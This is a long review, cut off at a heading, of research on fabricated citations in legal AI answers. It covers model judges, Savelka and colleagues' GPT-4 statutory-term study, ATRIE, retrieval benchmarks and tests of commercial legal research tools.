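Splitting answers into smaller points can also help graders agree, but only on some judgements. Enguehard and colleagues asked pairs of lawyers to grade 150 answers about contracts. The lawyers agreed on correctness 77% of the time when they scored whole answers and 88% of the time when they marked individual points. Agreement on relevance, which in this study includes whether anything important is missing, hardly changed, from 53% to 54%. Lawyers can often agree on whether a statement is true without agreeing on whether it belongs in the answer, so scores for completeness are less certain than scores for correctness.

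### Can a language model do the grading?

Grading by hand is slow, so many researchers use a model judge, a language model that grades answers. Butler and Butler used GPT-5.2 and found in their own review that its grades were 99% accurate. They attribute this accuracy to clear instructions and simple yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.2 was also one of the two models they were testing, which could have biased the grades in its favour, but it scored slightly lower than the other model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

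Other checks of model judges have been less reassuring. In *Beyond Case Law*, a model judge and human graders agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. Only the judge rejected another 10.8%, and only the human graders rejected the remaining 0.9%. As a result, GPT-4o's accuracy was 62% by the judge's grades and 72% by the human grades. The judge sometimes rejected answers that were true but not specific enough.

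Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in their Canadian tests. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked 20% to 29% of claims as unsupported, depending on the model and the search. The researchers then checked two samples of 25 of these claims by hand. One sample came from Gemma, which had received only passages from expert-chosen documents, and the other came from Gemini Flash 2.5, which had used an ordinary search.

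About 42% of the claims in the Gemma sample and about 60% of those in the Gemini sample were valid. Most of the valid claims were introductions, or conclusions that drew several documents together. For example, the judge rejected a valid sentence that only restated the user's question about employment insurance, because the retrieved documents didn't contain it. Other claims were errors, including one that presented a minority opinion from *Canada v. Vavilov* as binding law.

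From these samples, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the true hallucination rate is between 8% and 29%. The lower figure takes the lowest flagged rate, 20%, and assumes that only 40% of the flagged claims were real hallucinations. The upper figure takes the highest flagged rate and assumes that the judge was right every time.

This range is only a rough guide. With 25 claims in a sample, a measured share of 40% is compatible with a true share of about 23% to 59%. The researchers also examined only claims that the judge had rejected. If the judge wrongly accepted other claims, the true rate could be above 29%.

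**Agreement between model judges.** Zhao and colleagues also compared Gemini's judgements with those of two other models and found correlations of 0.68 and 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. Models can share the same mistakes, so agreement between them is limited evidence that their judgements are correct. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that three model judges agreed with one another far more than three human graders did, but the models' scores did not match the human scores well.

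Model judges also agree with experts more closely on some qualities than on others. *AppellateGen* (2026) tested models that write appeal judgments and compared a model judge's grades with those of four legal experts on 50 cases. The correlation was 0.77 for consistency of the verdict but only 0.45 for consistency of the facts, the quality most relevant to fabrication.

Correctness scores from Enguehard and colleagues' point-by-point judge had a correlation of 0.70 with lawyers' scores on a public set of contracts but only 0.26 on private data. Nearly all the answers in these tests were correct, so a few changed grades can move the correlations a lot. The other automatic methods, which included two ready-made judging prompts and several formulas that count shared words, did worse on both sets. Such formulas can give a high score to an answer that differs from the reference only by a missing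 "not".

**Errors in splitting and comparing claims.** Claim-level grading can also go wrong because a program must first extract the claims. A legal expert reviewed 968 extracted claims for Das and colleagues and judged 838 (87%) correct. Das and colleagues also found that automatic checking was particularly weak at detecting contradictions, which is a problem for the strict rates because they count only contradictions.

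Some published strict rates are higher than the ordinary rates, which should be impossible because every contradicted claim counts towards both. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* reports an ordinary answer-level rate of 8.3% and a strict rate of 16.6% for GPT-5 with BM25 search on civil code questions. The researchers may have compared the claims with different texts for the two rates. Until the discrepancy is explained, the strict rates are not a reliable measure of how many answers contradict the law.

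Studies of hallucination need judges that can grade text written by language models, and a model that grades people's work well may not grade that text well. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, examined whether a language-model judge could replace a human reviewer. When the standard was a single expert's grades, GPT-5.4-mini qualified as a replacement for grading solutions written by people but not for grading those written by language models.

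Rankings may be more reliable than exact rates. In the European Court of Human Rights study, the model judges and the human graders all ranked the three test conditions in the same order. But a ranking can be wrong if the judge wrongly flags a larger share of one system's claims than another's. In the Canadian tests, the judge flagged 20% of Gemma's claims and 23% of Gemini's in the conditions that the researchers sampled. Adjusting each figure by the share of that system's sampled flags that were real errors gives about 12% for Gemma and 9% for Gemini, which reverses the order. The samples are too small to establish which system was better, but they show that uneven judging can affect a comparison as much as a difference of three percentage points.

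## What happened when GPT-4 was given court passages to explain statutory terms?

In 2023, Savelka and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, explain 42 terms from US federal statutes, once from memory and once with sentences from court decisions in the prompt. As far as they knew, this was the first study to compare GPT-4's explanations of legal terms with and without retrieved case law. Two legal scholars compared the results. In the explanations from memory, the scholars found citations to cases that they could not trace and invented accounts of real ones. They found neither in the explanations based on court passages, and the researchers concluded that adding the passages "appears to eliminate the issue of hallucination".

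The study is good evidence that relevant passages reduce fabrication. It is weaker evidence that they eliminate it, because the scholars checked only 84 explanations based on sentences that people had selected by hand from court decisions.

### The two prompts

Savelka and colleagues imagined a website of statutes where a lawyer could click a term and read how courts had interpreted it. Both of their prompts gave GPT-4 the role of "a legal assistant focused on statutory interpretation", along with the term and the provision it came from. Both ended by telling it to explain, in about one sentence or about ten, how courts had used the term. It was to summarise the patterns in the whole body of case law, cite the most relevant cases, and "strictly adhere to the case-law".

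Only the second, "augmented" prompt included the list of sentences from court opinions and citations, which it presented as the output of a legal search system.

GPT-4 therefore had two different tasks under the same instructions. With the list, it could comply by condensing text it had just received, and the researchers compare it in this role to a "word calculator". Without the list, it had to supply the case law itself, and the prompt did not invite it to admit that it knew of no suitable case. A more cautious prompt might have led to fewer inventions, but when Chen and colleagues later told three small models not to guess citations, one of them still almost never declined.

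The researchers left GPT-4's temperature, which controls how much its output varies between runs, at the default of 0.7. They generated one explanation per prompt, so a second run could have produced different citations.

### An explanation from memory

Savelka and colleagues print, as examples, two explanations of "navigation equipment" that GPT-4 wrote from the shipping statute alone. In the one-sentence version, it wrote that courts had generally read the term broadly, to include radar, electronic charts and automatic identification systems. In the ten-sentence version, it wrote that the term "has not been extensively litigated", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that courts had generally read it broadly.

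The researchers do not go through the citations in these two examples, but some are easy to look up. In the longer version, GPT-4 cited *In Matter of Hechinger*, 890 F.2d 202 (9th Cir. 1989), as a decision that a lack of working navigation equipment made a vessel unseaworthy. The case exists, and the volume, page, court and year are correct.

The holding is wrong. *In the Matter of Hechinger* (1989) concerned a 49-foot trawler that met waves of 20 to 25 feet on its way into San Francisco Bay. A crew member hurt his back and argued that the boat was unseaworthy because it had no handholds in the wheelhouse, too little fuel, an incompetent skipper and a vibration problem. He did not complain about navigation equipment, and he had helped to inspect the boat's navigational lights and radio before it left. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against him and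 upheld a finding that the boat was seaworthy and that the sea had caused the injury.

In the one-sentence version, GPT-4 cited another real decision, the Fifth Circuit's *U.S. v. American Commercial Lines, L.L.C* (2014). The reference was again correct, and a 2017 Fifth Circuit opinion cites the case by the same volume and page. But the case is unlikely to explain the meaning of "navigation equipment", because it arose from an oil spill after which the US government paid clean-up contractors the balance that the responsible company had not paid.

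Each version also cited a 2008 case against a company called Evergreen. One was a federal appeals court case against "Evergreen International S.A." and the other was a New York trial court case against "Evergreen Int'l Corp." Both citations were to volume 531, but in different series of reports. A model that assembles citations from familiar parts might well produce such a pair, although the resemblance does not prove that either case is invented.

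Radar and electronic charts are plainly navigation equipment, so a reader would learn something sensible about the term. But the account of *Hechinger*, the case cited in support, is inaccurate, and a lawyer who repeated it in court would be misstating a real decision.

### Where the court sentences came from

The augmented prompts drew on a collection that two of the researchers had published. *Discovering Explanatory Sentences in Legal Case Decisions Using Pre-trained Language Models* (Savelka and Ashley, 2021) describes how they built it. They started with more than 6.7 million US decisions from federal, state and territorial courts, split them into about 800 million sentences, and searched for 42 phrases from the US Code, the official collection of federal statutes. The phrases came from 20 areas of regulation and included "audiovisual work", "switchblade knife" and "electronic signature".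 The search returned 26,959 sentences.

Most sentences that mention a legal term do little to explain it. Savelka and Ashley give the example of "common business purpose", part of a federal definition of an enterprise. The meaning of that phrase could determine whether two restaurants with the same owner, in different parts of a city, count as one enterprise. A sentence explaining that common ownership is not enough would help a lawyer answer that question, but one that only introduces the phrase as the third test would not.

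Eleven law students sorted the sentences into four groups. "High value" sentences were meant to elaborate on the term, such as by defining it, giving an example, or showing how a court decided whether something fell under it. "Certain value" sentences gave grounds for some conclusion about the term's meaning, "potential value" sentences added something to the text of the statute, and "no value" sentences added nothing. For "navigation equipment", the high-value group included a sentence about a rule that tankers must carry GPS receivers and two radar systems. "Avionics are aircraft radios and navigation equipment" had only potential value, because it uses the term for aircraft instead of ships. The heading "Communication & Navigation Equipment" had no value.

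Two people with law degrees then made a second pass through the labels. Their agreement was 0.79 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa.

For the GPT-4 test, Savelka and colleagues used only the 1,853 high-value sentences, about 7% of the collection. The average was 44 per phrase, but "fermented liquor" had 402 and "leadership role in an organization" had none.

The longest and shortest lists both complicate the test. The standard GPT-4 of the time could take in about 8,000 tokens, and 402 sentences with their citations would probably have exceeded that. If the researchers shortened the list, they do not explain how. For "leadership role in an organization", the list was empty, so GPT-4 had to write its two augmented explanations from memory too. Those explanations could have provided slight evidence of how GPT-4 behaves when a search finds nothing, but the researchers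 do not report them separately.

### How ideal were the passages?

Savelka and colleagues describe the high-value sentences as the "ideal output" of a search system. The study therefore tested GPT-4 under ideal retrieval, with passages that people had already judged useful.

Search programs of the time fell well short of that ideal. Savelka and Ashley had trained several to rank the sentences, and scored the top ten results for each phrase with a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain:

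NDCG = (1 / *Z*) × the sum of *v*ᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1) over positions *i* = 1 to 10

*v*ᵢ is 3 if the sentence in position *i* has high value, 2 if it has certain value, 1 if it has potential value and 0 if it has no value. Dividing by the logarithm gives good sentences more weight near the top. A high-value sentence counts for 3 points in first place, 1.5 in third and 1 in seventh. *Z* is the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

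Random ordering scored 0.43 on average, BM25 scored 0.54, and the best of the trained programs scored 0.71. One common trap was a sentence that looked like a definition but only quoted the statute, which the lawyer already has. Another was a sentence that used the term in a different sense. The program with the best average score was good at rejecting the quotations but did not learn to reject the sentences that used the term differently.

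Researchers have since tried to do without hand labels. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) examines whether the task needs them, and *Prompting Beats Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that GPT models can rank such sentences competitively without task-specific training.

### How the scholars compared the explanations

For each of the 42 terms, GPT-4 wrote a short and a long explanation from each prompt, for a total of 168. Savelka and colleagues paired each direct explanation with the augmented one of the same length for the same term, which gave 84 pairs.

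The two scholars had long experience of labelling legal texts and were also co-authors of the paper. They saw the term, the statute and the two explanations in random order. They knew that a machine had written both but not which system had written which. For each pair, they chose the better explanation, or neither, on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** how accurately it represents the term and the courts' interpretations of it.
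- **Clarity:** how understandable and well organised it is.
- **Relevance:** how well it addresses the term with pertinent case law.
- **Information richness:** how thorough and nuanced it is.
- **On-pointedness:** how well it stays focused on the term and its interpretation.

To assess factuality, the scholars also had to confirm that every cited case existed. This check was demanding for 2023 and makes the findings on invented cases more reliable than a general impression.

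Other parts of the design are weaker. Only one scholar judged each term, so nobody can calculate how often the two scholars would have agreed. Each scholar also judged both the short and the long pair for a term, so any slip or habit of judgement could affect both. The augmented explanations copied formatting faults from the citations in the prompt, which might have helped an attentive reader recognise which explanations were augmented. The direct explanations also had badly formatted citations, so it is hard to tell how much the faults helped.

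### What the scholars found

The scholars preferred the augmented explanations on all five criteria, more strongly for the long explanations than for the short ones. They sometimes preferred a direct explanation, most often for its clarity, but never for its factuality at either length.

The scholars could also choose neither, so the augmented version may not have won every pair on factuality. Still, chance is unlikely to explain such a one-sided record. If the two versions were equally accurate and the scholars had seen a factual difference for only six terms, all six would favour the augmented version 1.6% of the time (½ multiplied by itself six times).

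The direct explanations cited real cases more often than the researchers had expected. A large majority of their citations were to real cases, including ones as intricate as *S.O.S., Inc. v. Payday, Inc.*, 886 F.2d 1081 (9th Cir. 1989). This is less surprising given that GPT-4 could choose which cases to cite, unlike in the test by Dahl and colleagues.

Several citations, however, could not be traced to any case. Savelka and colleagues report that GPT-4 had often made up the contents of real cases it cited, as it did with *Hechinger*, and that other cases were completely irrelevant. These faults appeared in both the short and the long explanations. The researchers concluded that a user would have to verify every piece of information.

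The scholars found no invented cases and no misrepresentations of real ones in the augmented explanations. The lack of misrepresentations is more impressive, because a model can avoid inventing cases by copying citations from its prompt. To describe those cases correctly, it must also match each statement to the right case while condensing dozens of sentences into one or ten.

The size of the improvement is unknown because Savelka and colleagues do not report how many citations GPT-4 gave from memory or how many of them failed the check. Without those counts, there is no error rate for the direct version to compare with the zero for the version given court passages.

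The comparison is also only indirect evidence about completeness. The scholars found the augmented explanations richer in information, but nobody listed the points that a full explanation should contain and counted how many were missing. GPT-4 had to leave out most of what 402 sentences about fermented liquor contain, and a preference between two summaries does not show whether it left out something important. The researchers note that the clarity result is limited too, because their judges were legal professionals and a lay reader might find the same explanations hard to follow.

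### Accurate reports of the wrong law

The augmented explanations still had problems that could mislead a lawyer. Many cited state cases, although the terms came from federal statutes. One used a sentence from a dissent, and another used a very old case that had since been overturned. Sometimes the cited court had discussed the right term, but in a different law. In the Westmark example, this would be like using a case about how quickly a shopper must return faulty goods to explain "a reasonable time" for returning a deposit.

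The sentence about GPS receivers and radar is probably an instance of this last problem. It describes a provision headed "Navigation Equipment" that applies to tankers. The appendix to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *US v Locke* (2000) summarizes Washington State's tanker regulations, one of which required GPS receivers, two separate radar systems and an emergency towing system. The match is so close that the sentence is almost certainly about this state regulation, not the federal statute that GPT-4 had to explain.

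According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the appeals court had allowed Washington to enforce all its tanker rules except this regulation, because federal law already overrode nearly identical requirements. The sentence has little weight as authority on the federal statute, but it is still a useful example of what people in shipping mean by "navigation equipment", which may be why it has a high-value label.

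Savelka and colleagues attribute all these problems to the search component, which they say gave GPT-4 poor material. But no search program chose the sentences in this study. The law students had judged whether a sentence helps to explain a term, not whether a federal court would follow it. State cases were included because the collection covered state courts. A search program that reproduced the students' labels perfectly would therefore have returned the same dissent and the same overturned case.

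System builders could fix part of this problem by restricting the search to federal courts and labeling dissents and overturned decisions. GPT-4 might have avoided some of the state cases without this help, since a citation often shows which court decided a case, but it was not instructed to weigh one court against another. Commercial research tools have also cited authorities that do not apply.

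Whether these explanations count as hallucinations depends on the definition. Savelka and colleagues use the word for made-up information, such as a non-existent case or a false account of a real one. Magesh and colleagues also count an answer as hallucinated if it cites a source that does not apply. By their standard, the rate for the augmented explanations was above zero. If the dissent and the overturned case appeared in separate explanations, those two alone would make the rate 2 of 84, or 2.4%, and the state cases could raise it considerably.

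### How much can zero errors prove?

Even under the narrower definition, a sample of 84 explanations is too small to rule out a low rate of fabrication. If each explanation independently has probability *p* of containing a fabrication, the chance of finding none in *n* explanations is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A system that fabricates something in 1% of its explanations would still have a 43% chance of producing 84 explanations with no fabrications.

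The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 84 explanations, the limit is 3.5%, or about one explanation in 29. Statisticians call this a 95% bound.

The explanations were not really independent, though, because GPT-4 wrote the short and long explanations of each term from the same list of sentences, and the same scholar judged both. A term with clear, consistent case law would be easy to explain at either length. If the 42 terms are the independent units, the limit rises to about 7%. The table shows how likely a clean result would be under each assumption.

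| True rate of fabrication | Chance of no errors in 84 independent explanations | Chance of no errors across 42 independent terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 66% |
| 2% | 18% | 43% |
| 3.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 7% | 0.2% | 5% |

In the last column, the rate is the share of terms for which GPT-4 fabricates something.

These limits are valid only if the scholars caught every fabrication, including any misstated holdings. If they caught only half, the limits would double to about 7% and 14%.

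The limits also apply only to conditions like those of the test, which used the 2023 version of GPT-4 and sentences that people had chosen. The LRDC (2023), the University of Pittsburgh research centre where Ashley works, told general readers that a retrieval component "appeared to eliminate the issue of hallucination", but did not mention that the test used hand labels instead of a search. A working system would have to find the useful sentences itself, and about 93% of the sentences in the collection did not have the high-value label.

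## Does the benefit survive when the passages are found automatically?

Retrieval usually still helps when a program chooses the passages, but the gain ranges from nothing to more than 20 percentage points. Few researchers have counted fabrications. The closest successor to the 2023 GPT-4 experiment is ATRIE, a system that explains vague terms in Chinese statutes using past judgments. Luo, Huang and colleagues designed it to work without hand-labelled sentences like those given to GPT-4 (*Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*, 2025).

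### How ATRIE finds and uses cases

Chinese law punishes theft from a "dwelling" more severely than ordinary theft, but the statute does not settle what counts as a dwelling. One court included a closed shop connected to living quarters, while another excluded a factory dormitory where workers only rested. To explain a term like this, ATRIE searches judgments from 1985 to 2021 on China Judgments Online, the official site of the Supreme People's Court. It keeps each judgment that cites the relevant article and contains the exact term in its "court view", where the judges give their reasons.

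Many of these judgments mention the term without explaining it. The language model Qwen2.5-72B therefore reads each court view and keeps only those that discuss in detail whether the term applies. It then extracts the judges' reasons and records whether they decided that the term applied. For one term, this step cut about 13,000 judgments to 332.

Yes answers outnumbered no answers by more than ten to one, perhaps because prosecutors mostly bring cases with strong evidence. ATRIE drops many yes cases so that the explanation covers both sides. Qwen then receives the article, the term, the extracted reasons and a sample explanation that shows the format. It writes an analysis of the term, example cases on both sides, and guidance on how judges weigh borderline facts.

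Luo and colleagues tested ATRIE on 16 terms chosen by a legal expert, using 2,642 cases (about 165 per term). Its search is easier than most legal searches because it starts with the exact term and the article the term comes from. Exact matching would not have helped the Westmark tenant, who wrote "landlord" where the court had written "lessor".

### An indirect test of quality

Luo and colleagues assumed that a good explanation of a term should help a reader decide new cases. They gave a model an explanation and the facts of a judgment that ATRIE had not used, without the court's reasoning, and asked whether the term applied. They used the same model to test each explanation. Qwen2.5-72B extracted the reference answers from the court views, and a manual check of 200 cases found that 98% were labeled correctly.

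In one test case, a man went to a prostitute's home for sex and then stole from her. The court held that the place was not a dwelling because she used it for business, not family life. With no explanation, the model got this wrong. With an explanation that Qwen had written from memory, it reached the right answer but hedged. With ATRIE's explanation, it gave much the same reasons as the court.

The scores below are macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro F1 is an average that gives each group of cases equal weight, regardless of size. Random guessing scored 50.32.

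| Explanation given to the deciding model | Qwen2.5-72B decides | Qwen2.5-14B decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.42 | 59.88 |
| Official interpretation by the Supreme People's Court | 66.54 | 65.23 |
| Explanation by legal professionals | 65.30 | 66.01 |
| Qwen's explanation from memory | 67.18 | 66.90 |
| ATRIE's explanation from cases | 70.87 | 70.39 |

Giving the larger model cases to read raised its score by 3.7 points. Its plain accuracy rose from 72.35% to 75.03%, or about 70 more correct decisions in a test of roughly 2,650.

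Luo and colleagues also added the search steps one at a time, using the 14B model to decide and keeping the number of cases constant. The score rose from 66.90 with no cases to 69.04 with cases found by exact matching alone, 69.60 after filtering and 70.39 after balancing. Exact matching therefore provided most of the gain. The gains from filtering and balancing could be due to chance, since accuracy scores on a test of this size have a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, although comparisons on the same test cases are somewhat more precise.

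The concrete examples seem to matter most. When the researchers deleted them from the finished explanations, the score fell from 70.87 to 67.41, close to the score for explanations written from memory. Deleting the abstract analysis lowered the score by less than half a point. Using cases also helped with other models. In a smaller test with three models writing explanations and three deciding cases, the case-based explanations scored higher in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 7.3 points.

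This test measures how useful an explanation is to a model, not whether it states the law correctly. The official interpretations come from China's highest court, but they scored below the explanations Qwen wrote from memory. Luo and colleagues think the official ones were too brief to guide the model. The deciding model also answered yes too often. Without an explanation, the 72B model gave about 6 yes answers for every no, when the true ratio was about 2 to 1. Qwen's explanations from memory lowered the ratio to 3.0 and ATRIE's lowered it to 2.7, so part of their benefit may have come from making the model less likely to answer yes.

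### Broader explanations, but hardly more accurate ones

Two people who had passed China's legal qualification exam also rated the explanations, without knowing which source each came from. These are their average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | From memory | ATRIE | Legal professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.03 | 7.18 | 7.68 |
| Informativeness | 6.21 | 6.76 | 7.03 |
| Standard legal wording | 7.53 | 7.76 | 8.00 |
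| Comprehensiveness | 6.72 | 7.15 | 6.12 |
| Readability | 7.38 | 7.18 | 6.26 |

Adding cases raised comprehensiveness by 0.43 points but accuracy by only 0.15, and readability fell by more than accuracy rose. One likely reason for the uneven gains is how the raters defined comprehensiveness and accuracy. A comprehensive explanation covers as many situations as possible, including those where the term does not apply, and ATRIE's prompt consists largely of such situations. People can't read as many cases. In a separate exercise, legal experts consulted fewer than 50 and took two hours on average to write an explanation.

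An accurate explanation has to agree with current statutes and official interpretations, which a longer list of cases does not guarantee. ATRIE does not check whether a change in the law has made an old judgment out of date, and balancing gives rare outcomes as much space as common ones. There was also less room for improvement, because Qwen could already explain these frequently used terms to some extent. Its explanations without retrieval scored only 0.65 points below the professionals' on accuracy.

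There are too few ratings to establish an accuracy gain as small as 0.15. Two raters scored 16 terms, so the gain amounts to about five points in total across 32 ratings. The raters' agreement was also only moderate, with a correlation of 0.42. If the gap between ATRIE's explanation and the one from memory typically varied by one point from term to term, the margin of error on the average gap would be about half a point, at least as large as the gains in both accuracy and comprehensiveness. The ratings suggest that case-based explanations are broader, but don't establish whether those explanations are more accurate.

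### Exams and questions about statutes

Tests with fixed answers allow far larger samples. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) built two in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*. Bar Exam QA contains about 3,000 multiple-choice questions from US bar exams and exam preparation, each with a short invented story. Housing Statute QA has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law in particular US states and territories. They tested two models from 2024 with no passage, with a passage found by a search program, and with a passage people had marked as relevant.

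Shin (2026) made a more recent comparison in *XLaw-JP-27B*, which adapts the open model Qwen3.8-27B for Japanese law. Before training the model further, he tested it on multiple-choice questions about specialised statutes and true-or-false statements about the Civil Code.

| Test and model | No passage | Automatic search | Passages known to be relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bar exam, GPT-4o-mini | 49.7% | 50.2% | 62.8% |
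| US bar exam, Llama 3 8B | 37.8% | 39.1–45.0% | 57.4% |
| US housing law, GPT-4o-mini | 48.2% | 71.7% | 78.0% |
| US housing law, Llama 3 8B | 58.8% | 65.7–70.3% | 75.3% |
| Japanese statutes, Qwen3.8-27B | 58.0% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Japanese Civil Code, Qwen3.8-27B | 64.8% | 79.5% | 80.6% |

Automatic retrieval barely changed GPT-4o-mini's score on bar exam questions but raised its score on housing law questions by more than 23 points. The search ranked a marked passage among the top ten for only 14% of bar questions, compared with 69% of housing questions. Bar questions describe events in words that mostly don't appear in the deciding rule, while housing questions ask about the rule directly. For housing questions, the researchers also limited the search to the relevant state's statutes.

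Retrieval raised the score of Shin's model from below the pass mark to above it on the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam. The score rose from 79 to 104 points out of 175 on the 2024 exam (pass mark 93) and from 88 to 105 on the 2026 exam (pass mark 99). Scores for a single system varied by 10 to 16 points between runs, so the exact gains are uncertain.

A stronger model may answer more accurately without retrieval than a weaker one does with it. On the Japanese statute questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.6% without retrieval, compared with 77.0% for Qwen3.8-27B with retrieval.

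Retrieval has helped less with long answers. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with eight search set-ups on writing full legal opinions for 81 German public-law cases from an exam preparation course. The largest improvement was 4.1 points out of 100, and three models showed no statistically significant improvement with any set-up.

The model solutions cite 52 different provisions on average, while the case descriptions cite only about four, so a search program has little information about which provisions to find. Even with 50 results, the best search found only 24% of the provisions needed. Better searching would not have solved the problem, because scores rose by only 2 to 6 points when the researchers supplied nearly all the provisions cited in the model solutions. Across 32 language models tested without retrieval, essay scores had a correlation of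 0.92 with how well each model could recite statutes from memory. Zubaer and colleagues caution that this does not prove that knowing the statutes causes better essays. The models with the best recall may also be the best at legal argument.

### Gains that the retrieved law does not explain

Zheng and colleagues included a control that most studies lack. They replaced the retrieved passage with a text about the rules likely to apply, which GPT-3.5 had written without retrieval. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on housing law questions was 68.5% with this text, about three percentage points lower than with real statutes. Llama 3 8B reached 70.2%, level with its best result from retrieval.

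Most of the improvement on housing law therefore did not require retrieving any law. Without a passage, GPT-4o-mini scored no better than chance, so almost any relevant discussion may have helped it. On the bar exam, the same kind of text lowered its score slightly, from 49.7% to 47.9%.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports a similar result. Its search programs mostly failed to find the law that the courts had cited, but retrieval raised the reasoning scores of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 4B by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The researchers suspect that seeing legal text, even if it does not fit the case, prompts a model to reason more like a lawyer. Scores rose more, by 0.6 to 1.3 points, when the models received the courts' actual citations.

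The largest reported gain is in *Legal-R1* (2026), where the small model Qwen3-8B averaged 27.85 on legal tasks without retrieval and 55.91 with it. But on LawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks, the version with retrieval averaged only 0.35 turns of searching or reasoning per task. If it rarely searched, something else in the set-up may have contributed to the improvement.

The design of a test can also make retrieval look more effective than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports very large gains on Polish exam questions when the search query included the correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that these gains would not occur in real use, because a person with a legal question doesn't know the answer. Their results on the real exam were still better with retrieval.

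Other studies do not compare answers with and without retrieval. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (2026), Wagle, Adhikari and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 answer 100 questions using retrieved Supreme Court cases, and human graders judged 84% of the answers truthful. The researchers credit their prompts and search with preventing fabrication, but they did not ask o3 the same questions without the cases.

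### When retrieval makes answers worse

For *Open French Law RAG*, Mukk, Queffelec and Cargnelutti asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 ten questions about French law in autumn 2023, each in English and French. Each model answered every version of a question twice, once without retrieved text and once with the four closest matches from a collection of more than 800,000 articles of law. Queffelec, a French legal scholar, assessed all 80 answers.

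| Answers, out of 40 | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a hallucination | 23 | 13 |
| Completely accurate | 2 | 6 |
| Partially accurate | 35 | 27 |
| Inaccurate | 3 | 7 |
| Logically coherent | 35 | 28 |

Retrieval reduced hallucinations but increased the number of inaccurate answers. Both can happen because Mukk and colleagues counted only made-up content as hallucination, such as a non-existent rule or a deadline that differs from the one in the supplied text. An answer that applied a real article to the wrong situation counted as inaccurate but not as a hallucination.

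Poor search results caused much of the trouble. Of the 160 retrieved excerpts, 114 were irrelevant. For a question about the principles of environmental law, the system returned provisions from the education code, a decree about wine and an order about a recruitment exam for forensic police. When asked whether a cow can count as real estate, GPT-4 relied on a retrieved article that applies only to certain rights of first purchase and wrongly answered no. French law can treat a cow as real estate when a farm needs it to operate.

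Retrieval worsened the answers of the weaker model, Llama 2, the most. Its inaccurate answers rose from three to six out of 20, and its coherent answers fell from 16 to 10. GPT-4 was better at ignoring irrelevant excerpts. Its completely accurate answers rose from two to six, though its inaccurate answers also rose from zero to one. Asked when the authorities can tow a parked car, GPT-4 ignored a rule that covered only motorbikes, while Llama 2 used it and gave a false 48-hour deadline.

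The study shows that irrelevant passages can do harm, but ten questions and one assessor are too few to establish how often. Newer models may also handle such passages better.

### What the comparisons reveal about fabrication

A model that picks one of four options, or answers yes or no, can't invent a case, so higher accuracy on an exam doesn't show that it fabricates less in written answers. The German essay scores don't show this either, because they measure the overall quality of an opinion and its overlap with a sample solution.

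Luo and colleagues report checking only one of their 16 terms for invented cases, "serious circumstances" in an article on luring, sheltering or introducing people into prostitution. Every case in ATRIE's explanation was real. The explanation written from memory contained ten examples, each with a defendant's surname and a court's verdict. The researchers describe these as apparently hypothetical and too abstract to trace, but a reader could easily take them for real decisions. Two of them concern forcing people into prostitution or organising it, acts the article does not mention.

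There seems to be no published count of false references in the newest models' answers with and without automatic search. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* has a fuller count for older models. Each model wrote 21 essays with sample answers in the prompt and another 21 with both sample answers and the relevant statutes, though a legally trained researcher chose these statutes by hand. A law graduate then checked every statute and precedent mentioned in the essays.

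The statutes reduced the share of false references from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus and from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3. Many of o3's errors may have remained because the prompts included no precedents, which the models most often got wrong. GPT-4o's share fell only from 11.5% to 10.2%, and only because it cited more law; the number of false references in its essays rose from 16 to 17.

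## Do commercial legal research tools still give false answers?

Commercial legal research tools have still given false answers in independent tests, although legal publishers have promoted retrieval as a way to stop them. The most detailed test dates from spring 2024, when Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools and classed between 17% and 33% of each tool's responses as hallucinated. The two publishers of those tools have since released newer products, but later tests are either narrower or leave those publishers out.

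### The tools and the promises

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate US legal research. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023. Thomson Reuters launched Westlaw AI-Assisted Research a month later and Ask Practical Law AI in January 2024. The Lexis and Westlaw tools search court decisions, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guidance written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers.

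LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, and Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval in the Westlaw tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues found no clear evidence from any of the companies for these claims.

The first version of their study, in May 2024, did not cover the Westlaw tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. They tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. Thomson Reuters objected in a statement, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *New Findings* (2024), that this product was not meant for researching cases and statutes and that the Westlaw tool was the right one for that purpose. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that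 the "nearly zero" remark was about the Westlaw tool, which the researchers had not tested. Thomson Reuters then gave them access to it, and it had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

### The 202 questions

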